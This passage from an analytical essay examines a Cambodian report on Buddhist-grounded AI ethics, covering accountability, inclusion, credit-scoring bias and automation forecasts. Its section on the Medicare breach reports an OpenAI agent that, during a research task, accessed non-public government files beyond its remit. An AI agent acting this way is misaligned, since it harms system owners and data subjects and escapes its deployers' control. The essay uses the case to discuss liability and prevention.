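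Some of CamTech's own writing is hard to reconcile with the report's certainty. In *Toward Humane AI*, Thu, Khieng and Muth (2025) criticise mainstream AI ethics for its binary logic. In *Góc nhìn Phật giáo về AI*, an essay translated into Vietnamese, Chhem (2026) likewise recommends a fourfold Buddhist logic with more flexible categories. In its classic form, this logic allows that something may be so, not so, both or neither. A philosopher who reasons this way might reject the question "Is AI conscious or not?", but the report's argument works only if the answer is a plain no.

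Human accountability for AI doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious. A company is liable for much of what its employees do at work, even though they are conscious. It chose them, gave them their tasks and could have supervised them better. The same reasons apply to a company that runs an AI agent. Control is therefore a better basis for the rule than consciousness, and Muslims, Christians and atheists can accept it without accepting a Buddhist theory of mind.

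### Understanding is a different matter

Torquato Cruz and Srun also say that generative AI lacks "commonsense reasoning" and that its intelligence comes from matching statistical patterns, "not understanding or intentionality". These claims about ability are now much harder to defend than the claim about consciousness.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The technology news site The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If understanding a concept means being able to use it correctly in situations nobody has met before, these systems understand a good deal of mathematics. A sceptic can reply that real understanding also requires an inner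 experience of grasping the idea. That may be so, but that requirement concerns consciousness, and a proof can't show whether anyone felt anything while writing it.

Common sense is a separate ability from mathematics, and AI agents still do things that a sensible office worker wouldn't. But accountability becomes more urgent as AI improves, because a weak system usually fails in ways its owner has seen before, while a capable agent can act in ways its owner never thought to prevent. If officials believe that people must answer for AI because AI is stupid, each advance will seem to weaken the case for accountability.

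### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its models had taken "actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

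The agent couldn't intend the breach in the Buddhist sense, and if OpenAI's account is true, the staff didn't intend it either. Since moral weight depends on intention, the report's argument seems to clear everyone of blame, which is the opposite of what Torquato Cruz and Srun want.

The Theravada tradition excuses accidents. In a story from the commentary on the *Dhammapada*, a popular collection of the Buddha's verses, a blind monk called Cakkhupāla tramples insects while walking up and down. Other monks complain, and the Buddha answers that Cakkhupāla did no wrong because he hadn't seen the insects and didn't intend to kill them. An AI company such as OpenAI could cite this story to defend itself over harm it didn't know about or intend.

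Unlike Cakkhupāla, who couldn't see, OpenAI could have checked what its agent was doing. Buddhist ethics also emphasises heedfulness (*appamāda*), the habit of taking care before anything goes wrong, and a heedful company might have made several of OpenAI's choices differently. For example, OpenAI gave the agent internet access. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that disconnecting the computer would have been enough to prevent such attacks. OpenAI didn't discover the June breach until about 11 August, and it didn't email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. People were responsible for that last month's delay, even if the agent acted by itself in June.

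The tradition also has rules that ignore intention. A Theravada monk who drinks alcohol commits an offence even if he thought it was fruit juice. This is something like strict liability, the legal principle that a person can be liable without meaning harm or being careless. Torquato Cruz and Srun could have cited this rule, which supports their conclusion more directly than the theory of consciousness does.

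Australian law has the same difficulty with intention. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company deploying it had the required state of mind, which is very hard if the agent did something they neither directed nor foresaw. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* also finds that liability is unsettled.

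One way around the problem is to punish the failure to take precautions. On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including options for a "failure to prevent" offence and consideration of compulsory incident reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Britain and Australia already have such offences for bribery. If someone pays a bribe on a company's behalf, the company is guilty unless it shows it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI version could depend on whether OpenAI had limited the agent's access, monitored its actions and reported the breach promptly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans an AI safety regulator.

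The Medicare case is simpler than many future ones because OpenAI developed the agent, deployed it and gave it the task. Suppose instead that a Cambodian clinic asks a startup in Phnom Penh for regional figures on dengue fever. The startup deploys an agent built on an American company's model, and the agent breaks into a Thai ministry's database. The American developer could have tested whether its model bypasses access controls. The startup could have restricted the agent to a list of approved sites and kept a record of its actions. The clinic made an ordinary request and could hardly have foreseen the break-in.

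A reasonable law would put most of the responsibility on the startup and the developer, since they could have prevented the breach at modest cost. It should also let the Thai ministry claim the whole loss from the startup, which could then recover the developer's share. Otherwise a victim in one country might have to work out how a model made in another went wrong before receiving any compensation.

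Torquato Cruz and Srun recommend liability rules that divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, but they don't explain how to divide it. Their lists of responsible people also vary. The summary lists creators and users, and a later passage adds sponsors. Torquato Cruz's policy brief lists those who "finance, program, and deploy" AI but leaves out users. All of them may deserve some moral blame, but saying that humanity bears full accountability doesn't help a victim decide whom to sue.

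### Turning states of mind into design advice

The report's practical guidance comes from two traditional lists. One is the four *Brahma Vihāras*, or divine abidings, which are attitudes towards others that Buddhists develop through meditation and daily practice. Torquato Cruz and Srun turn each attitude into advice for people who build AI.

| Attitude | Meaning | Advice for AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Mettā* | Goodwill towards all beings | Make systems helpful and never hostile to the user |
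| *Karuṇā* | The wish that others be free from suffering | Build diagnostic tools for rural areas and aids for disabled people |
| *Muditā* | Joy in other people's success | Release open Khmer models that other developers can build on |
| *Upekkhā* | Calm impartiality | Remove bias from systems such as loan scoring |

Muditā is the most interesting of the four because standard AI principles have no close equivalent. It gives a developer a reason to publish a good Khmer speech model and to be pleased when a competitor makes money from it. The advice on upekkhā is less convincing. An engineer can be calm and impartial and still build a biased model, because the bias is in the data. Finding it takes statistics, and the fairness principle in the UNESCO and ASEAN texts already calls for developers to look for it.

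The attitudes can also conflict. CAMPRA, the antibiotic tool, has to balance the current patient against future patients, and compassion could justify either giving the strongest drug available now or holding it back. A developer who feels compassion for all of them still needs to know how high the risk of resistance must be before the tool recommends a reserve drug. Doctors have to set that threshold from evidence about infections and deaths.

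The Noble Eightfold Path is the Buddha's guide to ending suffering, and its parts include right speech and right livelihood. The report's firmest advice, that AI professionals should avoid systems designed for "manipulation, surveillance, or weaponry", comes from right livelihood. It has a clear scriptural basis in a discourse that tells lay followers not to trade in weapons, living beings, meat, intoxicants or poisons.

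This advice might be awkward for some of COPAI's participants, which included the defence and interior ministries. The report addresses it to engineers looking for work and proposes no matching limit on what ministries may buy. The advice would also need a definition of surveillance, because the report elsewhere recommends using AI to watch forests for illegal logging.

In the report's account of right speech, AI should be truthful, gentle and unifying, so that people pick up good habits from it. But if a villager asks a chatbot whether a company had legal title to the land it evicted her neighbours from, an honest answer might be neither gentle nor unifying. In the *Abhaya Sutta*, another early discourse, the Buddha explains that he will say something unwelcome if it is true and beneficial, choosing the right time to say it, but will never say something false, however welcome. This puts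 truth ahead of harmony, and Cambodia's framework should do the same. Otherwise an official could use "right speech" to justify making a model avoid criticism of the government.

### Giving Buddhist values more weight

Torquato Cruz and Srun base their boldest technical proposal on right view, which means seeing things as they are. They observe that most models were trained on text reflecting non-Buddhist worldviews, and suggest "weighting" models towards local Cambodian and Buddhist values so that globally dominant ideas don't crowd them out. They don't explain how this weighting would work.

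A developer could make a model reflect Cambodian values by repeating Cambodian texts during fine-tuning. If a team has 10,000 Cambodian examples and 90,000 others, the Cambodian ones make up 10 per cent of the training data. Using each of them five times raises their share to 50,000 out of 140,000, or about 36 per cent. The team could also ask Cambodians to choose between pairs of answers and train the model to give the kind they choose. The cheapest method is to add written instructions to a finished model at the start of every conversation.

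A small team could apply all three methods to an open model. But repeating the same texts too often teaches a model to recite them, and a model trained on many sermons about generosity may quote them well and still give a farmer bad advice about debt. The team would have to test what the model does in realistic situations, including ones that don't mention Buddhism.

Few people have tried anything like this. Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, observes that Buddhists mostly use AI made by others and have put far less effort into shaping it. ("Upāya" means a skilful method of teaching, and "kalyāṇamitra" means a good spiritual friend.) Even a modest experiment by Cambodia could therefore contribute something new.

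The proposal combines two aims that developers should keep separate. One is to improve a model's knowledge of Cambodia and Buddhism, such as what happens at a Khmer funeral or what a monk may accept as a gift. Almost everyone would benefit from that, and the greater accuracy fits right view well. The other is to make the model favour Buddhist answers when people disagree. A Muslim pupil who asks a school's AI tutor what happens after death should learn what Buddhists, Muslims and others believe, rather than get rebirth as the default answer because a ministry gave it extra weight.

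Someone would also have to decide which values are Cambodian. A monk, a garment worker and a provincial governor might give different answers about whether young people should question their elders. If the government supports such a model, it should publish the training texts and instructions, and the people who judge the model's answers should include members of religious minorities.

### Generous AI and the Five Precepts

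COPAI tried out its ethics on its own work. Its "Generous AI" framework treats building AI as a form of kamma, and giving time, knowledge or free software as a way of making merit (*puñña*), which Buddhists traditionally earn by acts such as feeding monks. Torquato Cruz extends this to investors, whose funding of beneficial AI could count as "digital merit-making".

The accompanying code of conduct is inspired by the Five Precepts, the basic commitments of a lay Buddhist, though COPAI adapted them freely.

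| The precept is to abstain from | COPAI's commitment | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Killing living beings | Prioritise AI that doesn't harm people or communities | Covers more kinds of harm but no longer mentions animals |
| Taking what is not given | Respect privacy and intellectual property, and credit sources | Extends theft to data and ideas |
| Sexual misconduct | Keep professional integrity | Becomes much more general |
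| False speech | Communicate respectfully and constructively | Loses the explicit ban on lying |
| Intoxicants that cause heedlessness | Take care with sensitive data and social effects | Keeps the purpose and drops the alcohol |
| No equivalent | Design for collective benefit | Comes from generosity (*dāna*) |

COPAI kept the total at five by merging the precepts on sex and speech into one commitment. It's a pity that this removed the plain rule against falsehood, since chatbots state false things so fluently. COPAI also left animals out of the first precept, which matters in a farming country. A chatbot that recommends a pesticide to cashew farmers helps people by killing insects, which COPAI's code allows but which troubles many Buddhists under the original precept. Leaving animals out makes the code easier to follow, but it also removes one of the biggest differences between Buddhist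 ethics and ordinary AI principles.

Lay Buddhists take on the precepts voluntarily, and no court punishes those who break them. COPAI's code works in much the same way, and neither the report nor the brief describes a penalty or a case in which someone applied it. A voluntary code suits about 150 people who joined a project out of interest, but a company with investors to satisfy may need a stronger reason to delay a product. Torquato Cruz recognises that enforcement is the main challenge and suggests building ethics into procurement, grant rules and project reviews. For example, public funders could require applicants to explain in writing how their project will avoid harm.

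Relying on merit-making also limits who can contribute. COPAI praises its volunteers for working without pay, but students who need an income can't give up many evenings. If Cambodia relied on volunteers for its Khmer datasets, richer students in the capital would do most of the work, and their way of speaking would probably dominate the data.

### The three kinds of innovators

Torquato Cruz and Srun also classify the people who make AI, using categories from the *Putta Sutta*, a short discourse about children who surpass, equal or fall below their parents in virtue. In their version, the surpassing-born innovator (*atijāta*) sets out to relieve suffering, perhaps by building free tools for hospitals. The equal-born innovator (*anujāta*) obeys the law and follows accepted standards. The inferior-born innovator (*avajāta*) is malicious, exploitative or negligent. They say the government should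 encourage the first kind of behaviour, enforce the second as a minimum and punish the third.

This is easy to remember and works for obvious cases, such as a criminal who sells deepfakes. It works less well for kind people who make mistakes. Suppose four students build a free Khmer chatbot for parents whose children have a fever. They are unpaid, publish their code and want to save lives, so they look surpassing-born. They test it only on questions from friends in Phnom Penh. A grandmother in a remote province then describes a child's symptoms in local words, and the chatbot tells her to let the child rest. The child has severe dengue and dies.

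The students had the best of intentions, but the report also lists releasing a biased system "without due diligence" as inferior-born behaviour, so they belong in both the highest and lowest categories. If they had tested the chatbot properly in every province and it had still killed a child through bad luck, they would be surpassing-born innovators. Torquato Cruz and Srun say the typology classifies projects by intent and impact, but they define each type by its intentions and typical actions, so a bad result doesn't change the label.

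A bank that tests its chatbot carefully because it fears a lawsuit would rank below the students, even though its chatbot would be safer for parents. The typology may be useful in a classroom or for awarding a prize, where admiring good motives does no harm. An inspector should ask what the developers tested, what they told users and how fast they corrected mistakes, because someone can check the answers and even generous developers can fail.

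### Minorities, vagueness and the need for law

Buddhism is Cambodia's state religion, though the constitution also protects freedom of belief. About 2 per cent of people, or some 300,000, were Muslim in the 2019 census, most of them from the Cham minority. Cambodia also has smaller numbers of Christians and followers of indigenous religions. The Cambodian organisations on COPAI's participant list include the religion ministry but no Muslim, Christian or indigenous group. If a national ethics is written in Buddhist terms, these citizens could feel that the rules are not theirs.

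Chhem responds by treating Buddhism as a source of philosophy. In an essay in Vietnamese, he explicitly sets aside Buddhism as a religion and looks to its intellectual and ethical traditions for inspiration. In a talk for the National University of Singapore, Chhem (2025) said Buddhist thought could complement existing AI ethics and called for "culturally inclusive governance". Torquato Cruz suggests using AI to find shared ideas of tolerance in Buddhist, Hindu and Muslim scriptures.

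Much of the report's ethical guidance doesn't depend on Buddhist belief. A Cham programmer doesn't have to believe in kamma to agree that AI shouldn't hurt people or steal their data. The call for developers to support "individual spiritual growth" and the hope that AI will free up time for contemplation are harder to separate from religion. A rule should bind non-Buddhists only if officials can explain it fully without using a Buddhist term. The Buddhist explanation can then be an optional aid for those who find it helpful.

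Words like "compassion" are also too vague to guide an engineer, as critics often complain. But "fairness" and "human-centricity" are vague too, and governments still find them useful as headings for more detailed rules. Buddhist ethics deserves this criticism only if nobody writes the detailed rules.

A more serious danger is that the government will treat ethics as a substitute for law. Torquato Cruz and Srun value cultural ethics partly because it is "agile" and can guide people before legislation exists. A ministry that finds legislation slow and difficult could use a moral framework as an excuse to wait. Companies might like such a framework too, since a statement about compassion is quick to publish.

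Ethics based on virtue also leaves decisions to whoever holds power. At a seminar that the Center held in August 2024, the monk and scholar San Pisith described the *Dhammarājā*, a righteous ruler who embodies compassion and wisdom, according to CamTech University's *Buddhist AI Ethics Seminar Series 2* (2024). The ideal doesn't tell people what to do if their ruler lacks these qualities. At the March 2025 forum, Scheuer, the UN's resident coordinator, argued for AI based on rights. A borrower with a legal right to an explanation, for example, can demand one even from a lender who feels no compassion for her.

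The report seems to accept this in one sentence of its governance section, which advises using Buddhist ethics "sparingly and alongside legal instruments" to encourage good practice until laws and standards are ready. This advice is sensible, but it is easy to miss after several pages that apply Buddhist teaching to almost every aspect of AI. A library's summary describes the report as "anchoring" AI governance in Theravada Buddhism, which is an understandable impression but gives Buddhism a much larger role than the report advises.

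The proposed National AI Ethics Framework will show which version Cambodia prefers. Torquato Cruz and Srun want the public to be consulted on the framework, which they say should combine international principles with compassion, non-harm and fairness. Developers would have to consider ethics from the start of a project. Anyone planning a high-risk system, such as one for policing or social benefits, would have to assess its likely effects before using it.

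These are duties, but the report also calls the framework a "code of conduct" and a "moral compass", and it doesn't say who would check the assessments or stop a project that failed one. The government could resolve this by putting the duties for high-risk systems into a binding regulation, written in religiously neutral language, and leaving the Buddhist teaching to schools, professional training and voluntary codes. It should also set a date for the regulation when it adopts the framework. Cambodia's privacy law is still a draft after years of work, so without a date, "until the laws are ready" could mean a very long time.

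## Who benefits from AI and who takes part

A developer who wants to be compassionate still has to find out whom a new system helps and whom it leaves out. ESCAP's report approaches this through the commission's idea of inclusive innovation, which judges a government's innovation policy by what it aims to do, whose needs it serves, who takes part and who governs.

ESCAP's *Mainstreaming inclusive technology and innovation policies that leave no one behind* (2018) observed that technology had helped bring unprecedented growth to Asia and the Pacific, but that not everyone had been able to benefit. A committee of member states then recommended that ESCAP's staff provide tools for promoting and assessing more inclusive policies. ESCAP (2020) responded with guidelines covering four areas, and warned that no single approach fits every country. Torquato Cruz and Srun apply the guidelines to AI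 as four questions with eleven indicators.

| Question | Indicators | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Do the aims go beyond economic growth? | 1 | Goals such as health, equality and sustainability |
| Whose needs does innovation meet? | 2 | Support for work on social problems, and on the needs of excluded groups |
| Who takes part? | 4 | Measures to involve excluded groups, poorer districts, low-productivity industries, and development partners and social enterprises |
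| Who governs? | 4 | Measures to widen the say over priorities and over regulation, reduce risks, and share the benefits fairly |

All eleven indicators cover objectives, support or measures, and none measures whether a policy worked. A ministry that opened a coding course for village girls could count it as a measure even if nobody enrolled. The framework therefore helps to identify people whom a policy has forgotten, but it is a poor way to find out whether the policy helped them. Torquato Cruz and Srun partly make up for this by advising projects to measure from the start who benefits and who participates, using ESCAP's *Frontiers of Inclusive Innovation*.

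"Inclusion" can also mean several things. Take a woman who grows cashews in a remote province. She has access to a farming chatbot if she owns a phone, gets a signal and can talk to it in a language she speaks. She benefits if its advice improves her harvest. She takes part in building it if she tests early versions and the developers act on her complaints. She has a say in its rules if she can influence what the company may do with her photographs, perhaps through a public consultation or a regulator.

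Access to AI, participation in it and benefit from it do not guarantee one another. Villagers can benefit from software that finds a leak in their water pipe even if they have never been online. A borrower with full access to a lender's app may be worse off for using it. A company could collect 10,000 photographs from farmers, call the farmers participants and give them nothing in return.

### Cambodia's answers to the four questions

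Cambodia's digital and science policies already mention human development, public services and social inclusion, so they easily satisfy the question about aims. This doesn't tell us much, because few governments would publish a plan devoted only to GDP. UNDP's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, gives a better idea of the problem. Cambodia scores 0.606 out of 1, but its score falls by 26.7 per cent, to about 0.44, when UNDP adjusts for inequality.

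Torquato Cruz and Srun recommend putting small firms, small farms, literacy and rural services ahead of "showcase systems". Many AI tools for these groups and services would probably need public money. UNESCO lists a Khmer Braille project among the government's AI pilots, and a company looking for a large market would be unlikely to start such a project.

The evidence on access and participation consists mainly of a few numbers, some of them weak.

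| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 60.7% | 2023 |
| People with internet access, from another source | More than two-thirds | 2024 |
| People living within 4G coverage | 93.2% | Early 2025 |
| Primary pupils using the internet for learning | 4.6% | 2022 |
| Women among university students in science and technology | 17% | 2023 publication |
| Women in the ICT workforce | About 10% | Undated |

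Cambodia has nearly 19 million internet subscriptions, more than its population, because some people have several. Subscriptions therefore aren't a reliable measure of how many people are online.

Fewer than 7 per cent of Cambodians live without a 4G signal, but 30 to 40 per cent don't use the internet, so most people who are offline live within reach of a signal. Some are small children, since 29 per cent of the population was under 15 at the 2019 census. Others may lack the money for a phone, the skills to use one or a good reason to go online. Cheaper phones and services that answer in spoken Khmer would probably help them more than new masts. Better rural networks would still help students who want to follow a video course or build an AI tool, because fast, reliable broadband is largely unavailable outside Phnom Penh.

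The figure for primary pupils may count schools rather than pupils. Torquato Cruz and Srun give no source for it, but their phrase "for pedagogical purposes" matches a standard UN indicator that counts schools with internet access for teaching. If the figure comes from that indicator, about one primary school in 22 had such access in 2022. On either reading, an online AI tutor could have reached very few children at school that year.

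UNESCO found that the gap between men and women in internet use is narrowing, but the gap in science and technology persists at university and at work. Cambodian girls do well in reading and science in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, so poor school results don't seem to explain the gap in science and technology.

The 17 and 10 per cent figures cover different fields, and many people in the workforce graduated years ago, so the figures don't show that women drop out between university and work. The reason few women work in technology matters because scholarships help girls who can't afford a technology degree, but do little if employers won't hire the women who finish one.

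Income and location also affect who takes part. Students and small firms told the project that they rely on free AI tools because they can't pay for better ones. Torquato Cruz and Srun fear this will create two tiers of skills. Public university students, often from the provinces or middle-income families, mostly wanted a secure job, while richer students at private universities were more likely to want to start a company. This comes from consultations, not a survey, but it is plausible because a student whose family depends on her first salary can't easily give it up to start a company.

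Some organisations are trying to involve more people in AI. VBNK, a Cambodian charity, ran workshops in the north-eastern province of Ratanakiri to teach local NGOs to use AI for planning, translation and writing. The report describes this as enabling new people to contribute to the country's AI ecosystem, but the workshops mainly gave participants access to tools that other people had built. Open Development Cambodia, which publishes data about the country, comes closer to seeking a say in the rules for indigenous communities. It campaigns for them to control information about themselves and to consent before AI projects use it.

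Torquato Cruz and Srun propose a permanent advisory body on AI governance, made up of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. It could monitor results after the consultation project ends, but its members would have real influence only if ministries had to respond to their advice.

### A loan model trained on city customers

Automated credit scoring could help farmers and street sellers who have no credit history. It could also lead to what the report calls "digital redlining", in which a model trained mostly on data from city customers scores villagers too low and lenders turn them away.

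Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past borrowers, 9,000 from cities and 1,000 from villages. The model's only input is whether a borrower tops up their phone regularly. City borrowers who stop topping up have often lost their jobs, and 40 per cent of them default. Villagers often stop because they have little cash before the harvest, and only 10 per cent of them default. Among borrowers who top up regularly, 5 per cent default in both cities and villages.

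Among borrowers with irregular top-ups in the training data, 720 of the 1,800 city borrowers and 60 of the 600 villagers defaulted. The model has no data on where borrowers live, so it gives both groups the same risk of 780 ÷ 2,400, or 32.5 per cent. If the lender rejects everyone whose calculated risk is above 20 per cent, it will turn down all 600 villagers, although their actual risk is 10 per cent.

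The lender can find the mistake by comparing the model's decisions with what each group of borrowers really did.

| | City | Villages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 7,920 | 920 | 8,840 |
| Of these, borrowers the model would reject | 1,080 | 540 | 1,620 |
| Share of good borrowers rejected | 14% | 59% | 18% |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 44% | 80% |

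A manager who saw only the last column might be satisfied with a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. In the villages, it does worse than a coin toss and rejects more than half of the people who would have repaid. (Approving everyone would be right 88 per cent of the time, but a lender loses much more on a default than it earns on a good loan, so accuracy alone is a poor guide.)

The lender has to add information that separates the two situations behind irregular top-ups, such as whether the top-ups stop just before the harvest. Deleting each borrower's province from the data would change nothing, because the model never used it. Collecting more rural data wouldn't be enough either. With 5,000 borrowers from each place and the same habits, the combined default rate of people with irregular top-ups falls to 17.5 per cent, so the model would accept all of them, including the city borrowers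 who default 40 per cent of the time.

Real lenders only find out whether someone repays if they make the loan, so a lender that starts rejecting farmers will never discover that they would have repaid. It could learn this by making small loans to a random sample of the people its model rejects, and accepting some losses. The sample also has to be large enough for a reliable estimate. If the test had included only 25 villagers who repaid, the true rejection rate could easily have been anywhere from 40 to 78 per cent.

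A model can approve many applicants and still be unfair, because a family that can't repay is worse off with a loan than without one. The test should therefore report both defaults and wrongful rejections for each group. It should also compare the model with the lender's current practice, because even a flawed model might reach more farmers than a loan officer who lends only to people with a land title.

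### Promotion in garment factories

Torquato Cruz and Srun expect a similar error in factories that make garments, footwear and travel goods, where most workers are women. If a company trains an AI tool on its past hiring or performance records, the tool could learn to associate career breaks for childcare with less valuable work. It would then rank women lower for promotion and widen the gender pay gap.

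Cambodia's 2026 AI Governance Report doesn't name a Cambodian factory that uses such a tool, so this is a warning about what might happen. But AI tools can learn bias from past data. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after the tool learned from past applications to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

The example probably applies better to promotion than to hiring. A factory that needs sewing machine operators already hires mostly women, and it can test applicants by asking them to sew a seam. Choosing a line supervisor requires more judgement and draws on a longer work record.

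A bad measure of performance can disadvantage women even if no manager is prejudiced. If two women sew at the same speed and one takes four months off after having a baby, her output for the year will be a third lower. A model trained on annual output will rate her lower, while one trained on output per hour worked will rate them equally.

Removing workers' sex from the records won't solve this, because the gap in employment remains. The factory should instead compare the scores of men and women with similar hourly output and quality. It should also check whether the people it promoted did well as supervisors, because a model trained only on who got promoted will copy the preferences of whoever made those decisions.

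### Where the 88 per cent figure comes from

The report's warning that automation threatens 88 per cent of textile, clothing and footwear workers comes from a 2016 paper that Jae-Hee Chang and Phu Huynh wrote for the International Labour Organization (ILO). They used a method that two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, had published in 2013 for the United States:

1. Frey and Osborne, with other specialists, judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations.
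2. They used these judgements to train a statistical model, along with official descriptions of how much each job requires dexterity, originality and dealing with people.
3. The model estimated a probability of automation for each of 702 American occupations.
4. Chang and Huynh matched these estimates to occupations in Cambodia and four other ASEAN countries.
5. They counted everyone in an occupation with a probability of at least 70 per cent as being at high risk.

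The 88 per cent is therefore a share of workers, not the probability that any one of them will lose her job. It measures only whether machines could technically do the work within a decade or two, not whether a factory in Phnom Penh would find it worthwhile to buy them, which depends on wages, interest rates and the price of electricity. Torquato Cruz and Srun recognise some of this when they write that the cost of equipment and energy may slow the change.

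A more basic weakness is that everyone with the same job title gets the same score. A large share of garment workers are sewing machine operators, so the result depends heavily on one estimate for one American occupation. If that estimate had been just under 70 per cent, most of these workers would not have been in the high-risk group.

Most jobs also combine several tasks, and a machine can do only some of them. When researchers for the OECD looked at the tasks individual workers perform, they put 9 per cent of American jobs at high risk, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent.

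Employment in the industry has grown since the study. Cambodia's exporting garment and footwear factories employed roughly 600,000 people in 2016. By 2024 official counts were above 900,000, though these also included workers making travel goods. This growth doesn't disprove the forecast, because Chang and Huynh's period of a decade or two runs until about 2036, and advances in AI could still produce cheap robots that handle soft, stretchy cloth well. But the 88 per cent figure doesn't describe what has happened so far. The Star's *Cambodia's garment industry needs AI, robotics to stay competitive* (August 2026) still described the industry as needing to move beyond labour-intensive production.

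Cambodian garment workers face more immediate threats than robots. The Thai news site Prachatai (2026) reported in July that the factories faced a 19 per cent American tariff, and that orders were steady but uncertainty was growing. By December, factories were closing amid wider economic turmoil, according to The Star's *From 7-Eleven exits to factory closures* (2026).

Refusing to automate could also lead to job losses if buyers move their orders to more efficient factories abroad. A factory that replaces 50 fabric cutters with a machine might keep its other 950 workers, or it might lose the orders anyway. Retraining and income support should be available to anyone who loses factory work, because a dismissed worker needs the same help whether the cause was a robot, a tariff or a bankrupt employer.

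In a newer study of ASEAN, published on 8 July 2026, the ILO estimates that nearly 80 million people, or 22.9 per cent of workers, are in occupations where AI could automate or assist with some of the work, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Only 3.3 per cent are in the most exposed occupations, and about 67 per cent are in occupations where the ILO identified no exposure. It found little sign that AI had caused large job cuts.

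The two studies measure different things, so these numbers don't show that the danger has shrunk since 2016. Eco-Business' *Women, young workers to be hardest hit by AI disruption in Asean* explains that the earlier study included robots and other machines, while the new one concerns generative AI. Generative AI can draft letters but can't sew clothes, so the women it affects most are more likely to work in an office than on a sewing line.

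Junior office workers are a second group for Cambodia to consider. Students told COPAI that they preferred traditional, stable careers such as accounting and management. Much of a junior accountant's work is checking invoices and preparing reports, which generative AI already does well. As a farming country, Cambodia probably has a smaller share of such jobs than ASEAN as a whole, but many families hope a degree will lead to one.

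### COPAI's own record and the missing targets

COPAI's target of 40 per cent women, or about 60 people, was ambitious compared with the share of women in the ICT workforce, but less so given that the group also included officials, business people and students from other fields. The report doesn't show whether the project met the target, but the organisers recorded attendance, so they could presumably still publish the number of women who attended.

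The acknowledgements identify two women among the report's eight named reviewers and two among its four supervisors. Both authors are men. This group is too small to show much about the sessions.

Online sessions brought in people from outside Phnom Penh. But of the 11 Cambodian universities and colleges on the participant list, only the University of South-East Asia in Siem Reap is clearly a provincial institution. VBNK and Open Development Cambodia, which the report praises for their work with provincial and indigenous communities, are not on the list.

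COPAI did best at involving young people. Students built prototypes, reviewed the report and presented their own findings. It did less well at sharing control over priorities, because senior ministry officials worked on the national vision before most other participants joined. By ESCAP's four questions, the project had broad aims and served local needs, but it was uneven on participation and weak on governance. That is a respectable result for a small project with volunteers, but the project was a good deal less inclusive than the word "inclusive" suggests.

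The report sets no measurable inclusion goals. Its recommendation on inclusive innovation calls for the government to design AI for women, rural people, disabled people and small firms, encourage low-cost tools and let communities help design them. The recommendation gives no numbers or deadlines and names no official responsible. This is odd because an earlier chapter describes the lack of measurable outcomes as a problem and advises the government to add inclusion targets to its existing strategies.

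Torquato Cruz and Srun may have reasonably thought that two authors shouldn't choose targets for a government, or that the data was too poor, but they could still have suggested which figures to collect first. For example, the education ministry could publish women's share of technology students every year and aim to raise it from 17 to 30 per cent by 2032. Anyone could then see whether scholarships and recruitment were working.

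A national average can rise without any gain for the people a target is meant to help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two-fifths of Cambodians live in cities, where 80 per cent are online, and the rest live in villages, where 48 per cent are online. The national figure is 61 per cent. If everyone in the cities went online, it would rise to 69 per cent with no new users in the villages. A useful target for internet access would therefore need a separate rural figure, and preferably one for rural women too.

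The national AI strategy is the obvious place for such targets. The OECD's catalogue entry for the draft, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), lists six priorities, including skills, data and infrastructure, AI use in particular sectors, and ethical and responsible AI. The telecommunications ministry could add a rural target and a target for women to the skills priority before the government adopts the strategy, while the text is still easy to change.

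## Fraud, disinformation and surveillance

Villagers who go online for the first time are also exposed to fraud. Besides unequal access, ESCAP's report mentions three kinds of harm: criminals use AI to steal, social media companies fail to deal with harmful posts in Khmer, and governments use AI to watch people. It covers them in scattered passages, some only a sentence long.

| Harm | Where the report covers it | Remedy it offers |
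|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals | Short passages in its profiles of the finance and interior ministries | AI that detects fraud; a role for the Interior Ministry and police in AI governance |
| Failure by platforms | One paragraph on moderation and another on deepfakes and chatbots | Lessons for the public in digital safety and in judging AI content |
| Misuse by the state | Separate sentences on surveillance and on regulators' demands for data | The Personal Data Protection Law, rights groups as watchdogs, assessments of high-risk systems |

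None of the ten sets of recommendations mentions fraud, and none places a duty on social media companies.

### Scam compounds in Cambodia

Torquato Cruz and Srun write that crime groups in South-East Asia increasingly use deepfakes and malware for online fraud. Many of these groups work from Cambodia, which they don't mention. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) describes the region as a hub for gangs that run fake romances and cryptocurrency investments, often from fortified compounds, and singles out Cambodia and Myanmar. Some of the people who send the scam messages do so willingly, but traffickers have forced others into the work.

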